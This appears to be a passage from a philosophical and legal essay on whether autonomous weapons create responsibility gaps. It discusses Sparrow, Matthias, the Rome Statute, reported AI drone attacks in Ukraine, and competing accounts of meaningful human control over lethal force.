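An army could do things to a robot that look like punishment. Sparrow imagines a future robot soldier whose wages the army could dock for small offences. For worse ones, the army could restrain the robot, send electric shocks through the sensors with which it detects damage, or destroy it. These measures might satisfy people's desire for revenge, but Sparrow says that on the most plausible theories, punishment has to make the offender suffer in a way that moves other people. To test for this, he supposes that another machine turns out to have dropped the bomb. If the robot had really been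 punished, people would feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it something in return. Hardly anyone would feel this about a drone that the army had scrapped.

Switching a drone off stops it from killing again, as grounding a faulty aircraft prevents another crash. Retraining the software may even correct the same error in every drone that uses it, which a prison sentence cannot do for an army's other soldiers. These are good reasons to do both, but neither holds the drone to account. The threat of prison deters a soldier who weighs the penalty against the possible gain, whereas engineers change the drone directly.

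It also makes no sense to blame a machine, because blame is addressed to someone who can understand that an act was wrong and regret it. A drone can do neither, and the relatives would have no reason to accept programmed apologies as remorse. A drone also cannot owe compensation, since it owns nothing and its owner would have to pay. Human Rights Watch adds that international criminal courts generally try only human beings. Changing that rule would not help, because a machine could not understand that the court had condemned it.

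Of the things accountability requires, a machine comes closest to providing an explanation. The drone's records could show the picture, the label the software gave it and the software's confidence in that label more reliably than an operator's memory could. But they would explain the strike as a flight recorder explains a crash, by showing what happened. Investigators could not ask the drone to justify what it did, or blame it if the justification was poor.

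Sparrow then considers a hypothetical machine that could suffer in the required sense. People could punish it and hold it responsible, but they would also owe it the concern they owe a person. Armies want robots so that they can fight without losing soldiers, and the destruction of such a machine would be as bad as a soldier's death. "Our machines would have become our soldiers", he writes. Sparrow's dilemma is that a machine cannot answer for a death unless it can be punished, and a machine that can be punished is no longer a mere weapon. He doubts that any machine will ever be capable of being punished, and argues that expert tactical knowledge and very fast decisions would not be enough to make it so.

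The dilemma depends on a link between punishment and suffering, which Sparrow qualifies in a note. If punishment is meant to educate or rehabilitate offenders, it may not require them to suffer. The dilemma also leaves open what to do with a machine that could be punished. Such a machine would be in the position of a human soldier, who may often fire without anyone else's approval, so premise 3 would no longer be a reason to require approval for its attacks. The premise is therefore a claim about present and foreseeable machines, and it seems correct about them.

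Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers. A child with a rifle can choose whom to shoot but does not understand killing well enough to deserve punishment for it, and the adults who gave the orders do not fully control what the child does. Sparrow thinks autonomous weapons will be in a similar position, partly because he believes it would be unfair to blame their commanders.

### The objection that no weapon was ever accountable

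A rifle cannot be held to account for a death, but people don't treat this as a reason to ban rifles. The same is true of some weapons that act without a human. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Accountability for AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons* counts mines among the oldest autonomous weapons, since pressure or a magnetic trigger sets them off with no one watching. A 1997 treaty prohibits anti-personnel mines because they cannot tell civilians from combatants, not because they cannot be held to account. Anti-vehicle mines remain lawful within limits, although no human approves each explosion. The engineer Zena Assaad argues that the people who choose to use AI weapons in a particular setting make the decisions about life and death, and that the weapons do not. On this view, premise 3 is true but adds nothing to the argument.

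The objection is right that premise 3 does not distinguish autonomous weapons from other weapons. Premise 3 rules out one way of satisfying premise 2. If a drone could answer for its mistakes as a soldier can, there would be someone to hold to account even when no human had approved the attack. Nobody needs to rule this out for a rifle, because the person holding it chose the target. With an autonomous weapon, the software selects the target, so the argument needs a premise stating that the software cannot answer for the attack in the soldier's place. That premise does not show that no one else can.

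In the summer of 2026, a Russian drone guided by AI killed three civilians in Ukraine. The New York Times reported that the drone was fully autonomous, but Sparrow was not sure. In an interview with Jacobin, *The Killer AI Robots Are Already Here* (2026), he pointed out that the drone was built to recognise propane tanks and crash into them, and that a human had chosen this kind of target and the filling station to attack. If those choices are enough to make that person responsible for the three deaths, it does not matter that the drone cannot be held responsible.

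## Whether anyone is responsible when no human approved the attack

Premise 4 is that if no human authorised an attack, nobody can fairly be held to account for it. An obvious objection is that the people who built, bought or switched on the weapon can be. Supporters reply that none of these people both foresaw the attack and controlled it, so it would be unfair to blame any of them.

### The argument for a responsibility gap

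The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the phrase in *The responsibility gap* (2004), a paper about machines that learn. Responsibility for an ordinary machine is easy to assign. The operator can predict from the manual what the machine will do, and if it does something else, the manufacturer has sold a faulty product. A learning machine keeps changing after it leaves the factory, so its designers no longer determine what it does and no manual can describe its behaviour. Matthias concludes that sometimes nobody has enough control over such a machine to be responsible for its actions.

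Sparrow applied this reasoning to weapons three years later. In his example, an aircraft controlled by AI deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their arms, perhaps because it has calculated that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human who did this would face trial for a war crime, and Sparrow asks whom a court should try when the aircraft made the decision.

Sparrow thinks it would be fair to blame the programmers only if they were negligent. If they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, the army takes over the responsibility by using it anyway. The more a system learns from its surroundings, the less its makers can predict or control it, and he compares them to parents whose children have left home.

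Armies prefer to hold the commander responsible, and Sparrow accepts this for the weapons that existed in 2007. An officer who orders long-range artillery fire knows that some shells may miss and is responsible for those that do. Sparrow thinks the comparison with artillery fails once a weapon really chooses its own targets, because the officer's orders then influence the attack but do not determine it. Since the machine cannot be punished, he concludes that using such weapons is unfair either to the people they kill or to the officer who takes the blame.

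It is unclear how many weapons this covers. Sparrow admits that the sense in which a machine "could" attack a different target is somewhat mysterious. The software in the desert-road case has no aims and merely put the wrong label on a truck. The commander who used it knew that some labels would be wrong but not which ones, much as an artillery officer knows that some shells will go astray. On Sparrow's account, that commander may therefore be responsible.

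However, the comparison with artillery is imperfect. A stray shell lands near its target, so the officer can check who lives there. The drone's errors depend on which objects its software might mistake for a rocket launcher, and nobody has a complete list of them. A commander could study the road carefully and still not think of drilling pipes.

### Blame, explanation and prevention

Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci, in *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (2021), argue that the term "responsibility gap" covers four different problems. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, list them as gaps in culpability, moral accountability, public accountability and active responsibility.

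A *culpability gap* exists if someone died wrongfully and nobody deserves blame. In a *moral accountability gap*, the people involved cannot explain their part in the death to those it affected, because they do not understand the system well enough. In a *public accountability gap*, officials similarly cannot give parliament or the public a proper explanation. *Active responsibility* concerns prevention, and is missing if, for example, the engineers assume the commander will look out for drilling crews, while the commander assumes the engineers trained the software on pictures of pipe trucks.

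These gaps can occur separately. The gap in prevention can exist for years before anyone is killed. A commander who took every reasonable precaution may be blameless and still able to explain the decision fully, while a careless commander may deserve blame but have no idea why the software chose the truck.

The commander can explain why the drone was switched on that morning, so premise 4 needs a reason why this explanation is not enough.

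### Whether commanders control the harm

In *Responsibility for Killer Robots* (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that the case for a responsibility gap wrongly assumes that commanders have no control over whether autonomous weapons inflict harm. A commander may be unable to determine which vehicle an autonomous drone attacks, but can determine whether it attacks anything by deciding whether to launch it. Similarly, an officer does not control every movement of a platoon of human troops, yet being in command can make the officer responsible for what the platoon does.

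Many people have this kind of control, so having it is not enough to make someone responsible. The defence minister who bought the drones and the mechanic who refuelled one that morning could also have prevented the deaths, but few people would blame the mechanic. Himmelreich's argument removes one obstacle to blaming the commander, but Matthias's other condition for responsibility, knowledge, must still be met.

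To be responsible, the commander needs to know only that the risk exists. Suppose tests showed the software misidentifying one vehicle in a thousand, and the commander had read the results. The commander could not foresee the death of these three people but did foresee that deaths like theirs might happen. If the risk was too high for what the mission could achieve, the commander was wrong to take it and deserves blame. If the risk was acceptable, the commander may deserve no blame, but the same would be true of an officer who took an equally acceptable risk with artillery. Unpredictability therefore excuses the commander only if nobody could reasonably have estimated the risk. Even then, launching a weapon with an unknown error rate over a road that civilians use may itself be reckless.

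### The dog and its handler

Deane-Peter Baker, an ethicist who opposes a ban on autonomous weapons, compares such a weapon to a military dog. The dog perceives things its handler cannot, decides for itself whom to bite, and sometimes bites the wrong person. People hold the handler responsible for the bite, since the dog cannot be, and the handler knew what the dog was trained to do and decided where to release it. They do not infer from the dog's lack of responsibility that armies may not use dogs.

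The comparison shows that a human who sends out an agent can still be responsible for what it does on its own, which Sparrow denies. It also suggests that responsible use includes training and testing the animal and keeping it away from places where it cannot tell friend from enemy.

But a handler usually stays close enough to watch the dog and call it back. That resembles a human on the loop, whereas the commander in the desert case could neither see the truck nor stop the drone. Handlers also know their dogs and have a good idea of what provokes them, while software can fail in ways that surprise even its makers, and thousands of drones may share the same fault. Finally, many legal systems make a dog's owner pay for a bite even if the owner was careful, so having to pay doesn't show that the owner deserves blame.

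### Responsibility shared by many people

The philosopher Seumas Miller, who discusses autonomous weapons in *Shooting to Kill* (2016), argues that it is a mistake to look for a single culprit. Armies act through many people who each do part of a joint task. On his view, collective responsibility belongs to those individuals, each jointly with the others, and not to the army as something separate from its members. For an autonomous weapon, the people responsible may include the politicians who approved it, the designers, the commander and the person who activated it.

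Shared responsibility answers an argument by elimination such as Sparrow's, which considers the candidates one at a time. Two burglars who carry a safe out of a house together can each be responsible for the theft, although neither could have lifted the safe alone. Likewise, the members of a group may together have known enough to prevent a death even though none of them knew enough alone. The engineers knew that the training pictures included no drilling equipment, and the local brigade knew that crews were working beside the road.

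Unlike burglars who set out together to steal a safe, the people in the desert case did not share an aim of killing civilians. If the engineers and the brigade each reported what they knew, but nobody combined the two reports, perhaps nobody did anything wrong. In that case, saying that everyone is jointly responsible doesn't identify anything to blame them for. If someone should have combined the reports, the blame falls on that person rather than on everyone jointly.

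Sharing responsibility also makes it easier for each person to avoid it. Homeland Security Newswire's *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control* considers a weapon that keeps learning in battle and mistakes a civilian vehicle for a military one. It lists five candidates for blame: the commander, the operator, the developer, the engineers who trained the model and the authority that certified it. Each can blame the other four, so Miller's account needs an institution that records who had which duty. Without those records, joint responsibility will be impossible to establish in practice.

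### Accepting responsibility in advance

In *Accepting Moral Responsibility for the Actions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), Mariarosaria Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard propose another way to close the responsibility gap. They argue that people can knowingly accept responsibility for results they cannot predict. The person who deploys the weapon hopes it will work as intended, but agrees to be responsible if it does not. They call this a *moral gambit*. They require the attribution to be fair and the person to accept it as a judgement on their own character, so signing a form is not enough.

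The proposal addresses fairness, since a person who understood and accepted the risk has less reason to complain about being blamed. A surgeon who agrees to try an untested operation is in a similar position. But the surgeon's patient has normally consented to the risk too, and the people in the truck did not consent.

Taddeo and Blanchard limit the gambit to weapons that do not kill, and think it is impermissible with lethal ones. Their argument therefore supports the view that humans can be responsible for unpredictable machines, but not the use of those machines to kill without approval. It is also unclear how freely people in an army can accept responsibility. A junior officer ordered to launch a drone may accept responsibility only because refusing would mean a court martial.

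### The mental element of war crimes

Criminal responsibility is harder to establish, because a court cannot convict someone merely for taking part. Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, normally requires intent and knowledge. A person intends a result if he or she means to cause it or is aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. Under this rule, being aware that it might occur is not enough.

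The commander in the desert case meant to destroy rocket launchers. At a rate of one truck in a thousand, a misidentification will not happen in the ordinary course of a single patrol. The commander therefore did not intentionally direct an attack against civilians. The statute also makes it a crime to launch an attack knowing that the incidental harm to civilians will be clearly excessive, but the commander did not know that any civilians were there.

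Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) concludes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that prosecutors are unlikely to charge a commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while nobody can observe it. The attack may still have violated the law of war, which requires attackers to verify their targets, but a breach of that law is not automatically a crime.

This is a weaker argument for human authorisation than it seems. An operator who honestly mistook the pipes for launch tubes did not intend to attack civilians either, so human approval would make little difference to a prosecution. It would help only if the operator had realised they were pipes and approved the strike anyway.

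The result also depends on whether the court treats recklessness as enough for guilt. If it does, a commander who launched a drone after reading alarming test results could be guilty. The gap in criminal law is wider for commanders who took care than for those who ignored warnings, which is roughly right.

### Command responsibility

Command responsibility makes commanders criminally liable for crimes by their subordinates that they should have prevented or punished. It may not fill what is left of the responsibility gap, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. A drone cannot commit a crime, since it has no guilty mind, and the operator who switched it on may have done nothing criminal.

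Command responsibility also requires the commander to have had some knowledge. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), a paper mainly about cyber weapons, discusses the case of Tihomir Blaškić, a Bosnian Croat general. The appeals chamber of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that a commander is not liable merely for failing to find out about crimes, and that information putting the commander on notice had to be available. On this standard, knowing what a weapon can do may not be enough to make a commander liable.

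Article 28 of the Rome Statute sets a broader test for military commanders, who are liable if they knew or, in the circumstances, should have known. Malik and colleagues accept that prosecutors could use this test, but point out that a machine acting very fast may give no warning before it causes harm. The decision to deploy it may also come long before the attack, which makes it easier for the commander to deny knowing what it would do.

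The excuse is much better for the first truck than for the second. A commander who learns that the drones have destroyed a truck carrying pipes knows the risk, and sending out the same software the next day is a new decision. If an army's drones cannot report back and it does not inspect what they hit, it keeps its commanders ignorant of such errors, and that ignorance should not protect them.

### Changing the law

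The legal scholar Neha Jain examines ways to adapt criminal law in *Autonomous weapons systems: new frameworks for individual responsibility* (2016). One is to treat the weapon as an innocent agent. If a poisoner gives a child a poisoned cake to deliver, the law treats the poisoner as the killer, because the child is only the means. A commander who uses a drone to kill civilians could likewise be guilty of killing them. Jain also considers making people liable for deploying or supervising the weapon recklessly or negligently.

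The innocent-agent rule works well for a commander who wants civilians to die, but convicting that commander never required a new theory. The poisoner is guilty because of an intent to kill, which the commander in the desert case lacked. Most of the added accountability would come from lowering the mental standard for conviction. A lower standard would cover commanders who ignored test results or never asked for any, but still not careful ones. It would also mean that a person could be a war criminal through carelessness, which many governments would resist and which might weaken the condemnation the label carries.

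Crootof would make states liable rather than change criminal law. She borrows from tort law, the part of private law that makes people compensate those they injure. In many countries, a company that uses explosives has to pay for the damage they cause, however careful it was, because blasting is dangerous even when done well. Crootof argues that states should be liable in the same way for serious violations of the law of war by their autonomous weapons. Victims of such a "war tort" would not have to prove that anyone intended the harm or was careless.

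States already bear some responsibility of this type. As Malik and colleagues explain, international law attributes the conduct of a state's organs to the state, and an army is such an organ. The state's responsibility is therefore the same whether a soldier or a machine carried out the attack. Crootof's scheme would add a way for victims to get compensation and would give governments a financial reason to buy weapons that make fewer mistakes.

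Human Rights Watch's objections to compensation without fault also apply here, because governments may not agree to pay and the culpability gap stays open. But the argument from accountability assumes that a state cannot itself answer for a death, and anyone who rejects this assumption can accept premise 4 and still reject the conclusion.

### The theorem on accountability

Tibebu and Shemtaga try to prove mathematically when accountability must fail. Their theorem concerns groups of humans and AI agents that influence one another. They divide responsibility for an outcome into shares and set four conditions for a legitimate division.

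1. Only those whose actions affected the probability of the outcome can have a share.
2. No one's share can be larger than the probability that he, she or it could give to the outcome when acting.
3. At least one share must be more than negligible.
4. The shares must add up to 1.

The theorem applies only if the group contains a loop of influence that includes both humans and machines. For example, software might recommend a target, an operator respond, and the software then adjust to the response. The model assumes that each machine mixes what its human supervisor would want with a policy of its own, and that the mutual adjustments eventually settle. Each machine has an autonomy score between 0 and 1. This score is the probability that the machine does something its supervisor would not approve, multiplied by the fraction of its beliefs that the supervisor cannot infer. *A* is the lowest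 score in the loop, and *n* is the number of members in the smallest such loop.

The proof uses outcomes that depend only on the members of the loop, so only they can have shares of the responsibility. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that no member can give such an outcome a probability above 1 − *A*. By the second condition, the shares therefore add up to at most *n*(1 − *A*), but by the fourth they must add up to 1. This is impossible if *A* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*, which is two thirds for a loop of three members. If *A* is 0.7, the three members' shares can add up to only 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility belongs to no one. Audits cannot assign that tenth to anyone unless they also make the machines less autonomous.

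The step that limits the probabilities does not hold in general. If a machine with an autonomy score of 1 picks one of two fuel tanks at random, the formula implies that the operator who launched it can give a hit on the left-hand tank a probability of zero, but the operator knows that the probability is one half. Having no information about a choice is different from thinking each result impossible. Tibebu and Shemtaga also ran the model on 3,000 randomly generated groups, but these simulations used the same formula, so they could not reveal the problem.

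The second condition is doubtful as well. A soldier who fires into the dark for fun, with a 1 per cent chance of hitting someone, could have at most 1 per cent of the responsibility for a death. If the soldier acted alone, the other 99 per cent would belong to nobody, though no AI was involved. Most people would say that the soldier is fully responsible. Two people who commit a murder together are normally each guilty of the whole murder. If Miller is right about joint responsibility, the shares need not add up to 1.

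The model also doesn't fit a chain of command very well. Orders pass down from a general to a commander, who launches the drone. If the drone sends nothing back, there is no loop, and Tibebu and Shemtaga say that responsibility can then always be divided, however autonomous the machine is. The first condition also does not exclude a general outside the loop who could have cancelled the mission, since that general affects the outcome too. The theorem is more relevant to decision-support software that adapts to an operator's approvals during an operation. If the theorem were sound, it would count against some systems with a human in the loop but not against a drone that flies alone and sends nothing back.

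Even a successful division of responsibility might not help, because under the theorem, machines can have shares. If premise 3 is right, nobody can answer for a machine's share.

### The test near Bakhmut

Two attacks in Ukraine illustrate these arguments. In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the head of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist about a test near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar. According to Главком's *Автономні дрони без пілота вперше знищили окупантів в Україні*, a Ukrainian news report, ten quadcopters flew three to five kilometres in about ten minutes and then switched to a "Terminator" mode, in which software searched for targets and attacked them. The operators had no video and could not intervene, so if this account is accurate, humans were out of the loop.

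The evidence is thin, and there is no recording of the attacks. The army later inspected the area with piloted drones and found several dead soldiers and a destroyed truck, from which the testers inferred that the quadcopters had hit them. Інше ТВ's *Українські дрони з ШІ "Термінатор" пройшли випробування* (2026) adds that Kokhanovskyy was not present, that the military unit remains unnamed and that the defence ministry did not answer questions. PCWPlus' *Ukrajna már két éve tesztelte a teljesen önállóan ölő harci drónokat* reports that Kokhanovskyy's present company took no part, although he had first-hand information. The date is also uncertain. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* puts the test in 2024, while Главком places it during a Ukrainian counter-offensive, and the major one around Bakhmut was in 2023.

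Nothing so far shows that the deaths were wrongful, since soldiers are normally lawful targets. But a soldier who is surrendering or too badly wounded to fight is not a lawful target, and without a recording nobody can establish whether the drones killed any such soldier. The test therefore left deaths that nobody can fully explain, and it may also have left wrongful deaths for which nobody is to blame.

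If civilians had been in the area, the unit would have struggled to plead ignorance. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead", Kokhanovskyy said. Nobody could predict the order in which the drones would attack or the route each would take, but the testers could predict that the drones would kill whoever they found. The second prediction is the important one under Article 30, because a commander who sends such drones into an area known to contain civilians is aware that civilians will die in the ordinary course of events.

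OKO.press' *(Mroczna) przyszłość już tu jest* suggests that without an operator to blame, people could try to assign responsibility to the unit's commanders, their superiors or the politicians who introduced the system. A simpler charge may be that whoever ordered the test disobeyed the defence ministry, which Kokhanovskyy said forbids full autonomy in the final stage of an attack. That charge would apply whatever the drones hit, provided the ban was already in force and nobody had granted an exception.

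### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

In the attack that Sparrow discussed with Jacobin, a small Russian drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii. According to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), which summarises the New York Times report, the drone had a camera but no antenna for contact with an operator, and it flew in a group of about six that emitted no radio signals. Its small Nvidia computer was unencrypted, and Ukrainian experts said it held pictures of the terrain and code showing which kinds of target the drone could recognise.

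The missing antenna alone proves little, because a drone can follow a programmed route without any AI. El País' *Un dron ruso completamente guiado por IA mató a tres civiles ucranianos* notes that such a drone would not need an Nvidia computer. The New York Times photographed these computers in the wreckage of two other drones, but Meduza points out that the Times article does not show the wreckage of the one that killed the three people. The account of that drone therefore rests on Ukrainian officials and the experts who examined it.

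On that account, humans chose the petrol station and the software chose the exact target, probably propane tanks. No human could stop the attack after launch. Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the deaths and answers that the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". But they also chose the petrol station. A petrol station in a city usually has people at it, and anyone who sends explosives towards its propane tanks can expect to kill some of them.

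The software's choice of target may have had little to do with who died. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* reports that the drone failed to get round a nearby building and blew up before it reached the tanks. The same could have happened if a human had chosen the tank and left only the steering to the software.

Whoever selected the station can therefore be held accountable for that choice, along with any commander who ordered it. Under the Rome Statute, intentionally directing an attack against a civilian object is a war crime even if nobody dies. The station might have been a lawful target if it supplied Ukrainian forces with fuel, but Ukrainian officials told the New York Times that Russia had been aiming at civilian sites in its tests. Those who trained the software to recognise propane tanks may share the blame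 if they knew what it was for. The case for blaming Nvidia is much weaker, since it sells the computer to students and start-ups and says it does not sell it in Russia.

Nobody has publicly identified the people who programmed the drone, and Russia is unlikely to hand them over. The same problems of evidence and power would arise if a pilot had flown the drone by radio. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for Russian commanders over missile strikes on Ukraine's electricity network, and they have not been arrested either.

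Premise 4 is therefore false as it stands. If the reports are right, no human authorised the attack on a particular tank in Zaporizhzhia, yet it would be fair to blame the people who chose the petrol station. The premise is more plausible for weapons that search a wide area, such as the drone on the desert road. If its commander tested the software, checked the road and had no reason to expect a drilling crew, there may be nobody to blame for the three deaths. A careful operator who mistook the pipes for launch tubes would be blameless too, but investigators could at least ask the operator why this truck was the target.

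## What a human must know and be able to do for approval to count

Premise 5 is that if a human authorised an attack, others can fairly hold that human to account for it. This is plausible only for approvals that meet certain conditions. A clerk who signs a page in a language they don't know has not really agreed to what it says, and a signature made at gunpoint is not valid.

Responsibility usually requires knowledge and control. An operator who approves a strike must have enough information about the specific target and understand how the system that proposed it can fail. To have control, the operator also needs time to think and real power to refuse without penalty.

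### Removing one condition at a time

Suppose the operator in the truck case has all of this. The picture is sharp, a map marks where drilling crews are working, and the training course covered the objects that the software misclassifies as rocket launchers. The operator has ten minutes to decide and can refuse without being punished. If the operator approves the strike, the families can fairly demand an explanation, and failing to look at the map would be a bad one.

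If the screen instead shows only the words "rocket launcher" and a position, the operator can't see the pipes and can only pass on the software's verdict. But an operator who is free to refuse the strike can also ask for a picture, so approving it on the label alone is careless. The operator is to blame for acting on too little information, even though nobody could have recognised the pipes from that screen.

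Lack of time works in much the same way. Suppose the truck will enter a tunnel in four seconds, and half a minute would be enough to notice that the pipes stick out past the tailgate. If the drone holds fire until the operator approves, the operator can let the truck go, and an operator who approves in a hurry has chosen to take a risk. If the drone fires unless the operator objects within four seconds, there is no authorisation, because the human is only on the loop.

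Operators who don't understand how the software fails will find it hard to notice this gap in their knowledge. Suppose twenty pipe trucks use the road for every launcher, and the software recognises every launcher but also labels one pipe truck in ten as a launcher. Of every 21 vehicles, it classifies 19 correctly, which is about 90 per cent. But it labels three as launchers, and two of those are pipe trucks. An operator who has heard only that the software is 90 per cent accurate will trust a launcher label that is wrong two times out of three. Most of the blame then belongs to whoever trained the operator, unless the operator could have identified the vehicle from the picture alone.

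Finally, suppose the operator suspects that the tubes are pipes, but the last two people who refused a strike lost their posts. Fear of a penalty is not always an excuse. Soldiers must refuse an obviously criminal order, and the Rome Statute does not accept superior orders as a defence when the order was manifestly unlawful. Fear is a stronger excuse when the picture is ambiguous, as it is here. An operator who approves the strike out of fear still deserves some blame, but so does the officer who punished the earlier refusals.

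A refusal must also have some effect. Suppose the system passes each rejected target to another operator until somebody approves it or ten people have refused. If each operator independently has a one in ten chance of mistaking the pipes for launch tubes, the chance that at least one approves is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Although each operator can refuse, the ten together give the people in the truck little protection.

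The power to refuse is therefore especially important, because it lets an operator who lacks information or time decline to approve. It does not help with an unknown weakness in the software. None of the conditions requires certainty, which no soldier has. How much an operator needs to know depends on how many people may die if the approval is wrong.

People may be unable to meet these conditions when they work with fast, complicated machines. A 2018 post on the ICRC's blog gives three reasons for doubt: the limits of human thinking when people work with computers, the difficulty of seeing how an algorithm reached its conclusions, and the speed of autonomous systems.

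### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful human control* is control by people who understand a weapon and its setting well enough to make the decision to use force and take responsibility for it. Richard Moyes, who heads the British disarmament organisation Article 36, coined the phrase in 2013. Heather Roff, later his co-author, recalls in the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Magnifying human confusion* that he privately called it a political concept, meant to bring states into negotiations. Many governments adopted the phrase before anyone had worked out what it required.

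In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) offer a philosophical definition of such control. They agree that being in the loop is not enough, because a person there may have too little information or no influence over the most important part of the process. They start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of free will, which says that people are responsible for an act if the process that produced it responds to reasons and is their own. Someone whose phobia prevents them from going outside to help a stranger sees a good reason to go but cannot act on it. A brainwashed person may respond to reasons, but those reasons are somebody else's. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process through which people act, and from this they derive two conditions for meaningful human control.

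The first condition is *tracking*, which requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the facts on which those reasons depend. The term comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which asks what a person would have believed if the facts had been different.

1. If a vehicle is a launcher, the system identifies it as one.
2. If the vehicle were not a launcher, the system would not identify it as one.

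Both statements must hold across a wide range of settings. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that seemed to distinguish wolves from huskies but was detecting snow, which appeared in most of the wolf pictures. It would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. The software that labelled the truck was responding to a rack of long tubes, so it fails the second test.

A human in the loop can fix this failure. The software alone would attack the pipe truck, but with an attentive operator it would not. This suggests testing any approval procedure by asking whether it would have stopped the attack if the target had been harmless. Adding an operator who accepts every label does not change the answer.

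The second condition is *tracing*. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must be in a position to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may rightly blame them for those effects. The same person must meet both halves of the condition. Suppose the engineers know that the software was not trained on drilling equipment, but regard its use as the army's business. The commander accepts responsibility for the drone but thinks it can recognise any launcher. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a responsibility gap arises in cases like this, although everyone meant well and somebody knew about the weakness.

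Responsibility can also trace back to an earlier decision. A drunk driver may be unable to avoid a crash, but is responsible for having started to drink. Likewise, an operator who skipped training can't plead ignorance of the software's faults. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven hold that operators have a duty to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do, and that designers have a duty to make this check possible.

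These conditions help to explain when approval counts, but they do not show that approval is necessary. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a highly autonomous weapon could be under meaningful human control, and disagree with Asaro's view that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. But they doubt that commanders can currently meet the tracing condition. A commander would have to judge, among other things, whether the weapon can operate lawfully in that place, whether an enemy could tamper with it, and whether anyone could switch it off in time.

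Their account also leaves open whose reasons the system should track. A reckless commander may care only about destroying launchers, while the law protects drilling crews. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a weapon can be under meaningful human control while its user commits a war crime with it. This is awkward for campaigners who want control to protect civilians, but it fits the argument from accountability, because a commander who uses a weapon that way is easy to blame.

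AI that processes intelligence before the operator sees it makes both conditions harder to meet. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain* (Davidovic, 2026) discusses agents built on large language models, which plan and carry out tasks with little supervision. An agent told to find launchers might decide which sensors to use, which of two conflicting reports to believe and when to consult a human, and then show the operator a single finding. Davidovic argues that human judgement must at least be a main part of the explanation of why the army hit one target and not another. She thinks human judgement doesn't play that role when an agent has combined and interpreted the evidence, so armies should not use these agents for that work in lethal operations.

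Human intelligence officers also select and interpret evidence before a commander sees it, but the commander can question them, and they can answer for their mistakes. Davidovic's conclusion is most convincing when the operator sees only the agent's finding, and less convincing when the operator has the access and time to check the original picture and read the rejected report. She says it is unclear how far armies have gone in using such agents to combine battlefield data.

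### Judgement over each attack

In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing paper for diplomats, Roff and Moyes (2016) begin by claiming that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to use force with no human control at all. They also claim that a person who presses "fire" in response to a computer prompt, without understanding the situation, does not exercise control in any substantial sense.

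They list four elements of control:

- predictable, reliable and transparent technology
- accurate information for the user about the aim, the technology and the setting
- timely human action, with the possibility of intervening in time
- accountability to a certain standard

Three items on the list match the conditions in the truck case fairly well. For example, an operator who knows where the drilling crews are has information about the setting. The list does not include freedom to refuse without penalty, although an operator who is afraid to intervene is unlikely to do so in time.

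Roff and Moyes hold that a human must control each individual attack. They argue from Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which obliges "those who plan or decide upon an attack" to take precautions to protect civilians. They infer that a human must make a legal judgement about each attack, and that a weapon may not go from one attack to the next without a human order. A general's orders for the whole campaign would not be enough.

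Whether this amounts to a requirement of human authorisation depends on what counts as one attack. Roff and Moyes acknowledge that an attack can involve several uses of force against several objects, and that the law does not set exact limits on its area or duration. If the drone's whole day over the desert road counts as a single attack, the commander made the required judgement when switching it on. Roff and Moyes argue that a rule on human control should stop armies from stretching the word "attack" in this way. The Modern War Institute, a research centre at the American military academy, objects that requiring good information about an attack adds nothing, because the law of war already does so. That may be true of the information requirement, but a limit on stretching the word "attack" would add to the law.

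Roff, who helped develop the concept of meaningful human control, later complained that people had misread it. In her retrospective for the Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, she writes that it consists of processes and rules, and never meant that somebody must press a button for every engagement. She describes an imaginary aircraft that flies to a set of coordinates, assesses the threats there, chooses a missile, fires it and flies home, and she thinks it might satisfy the standard without a human in the loop.

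### Control spread over the whole process

Merel Ekelhof, a researcher who spoke with more than fifty people involved in military targeting, thinks it is a mistake to look for one decisive moment. In the ICRC blog's *Autonomous weapons* (2018), she describes an F-16 pilot ordered to bomb a military compound on a cloudy night in heavy rain.

Staff on the ground have identified the compound, confirmed that it is a lawful target, estimated the harm to civilians and recommended the bombs. Before take-off, the pilot receives a file with the coordinates and the results of this work. The pilot flies to within range, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the bombs, and the pilot presses the switch. Satellite signals guide the bombs to the coordinates. The pilot will probably never see the compound, and does not gather intelligence about it or carry out a legal analysis.

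Roff and Moyes's second claim implies that this pilot may not be in control, even on a routine mission in a piloted aircraft. Ekelhof concludes that control is usually shared among many people at different stages, and that diplomats should ask how the whole organisation controls its decisions. In *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), she again argues that meaningful human control is neither the only nor the best way to describe the human role.

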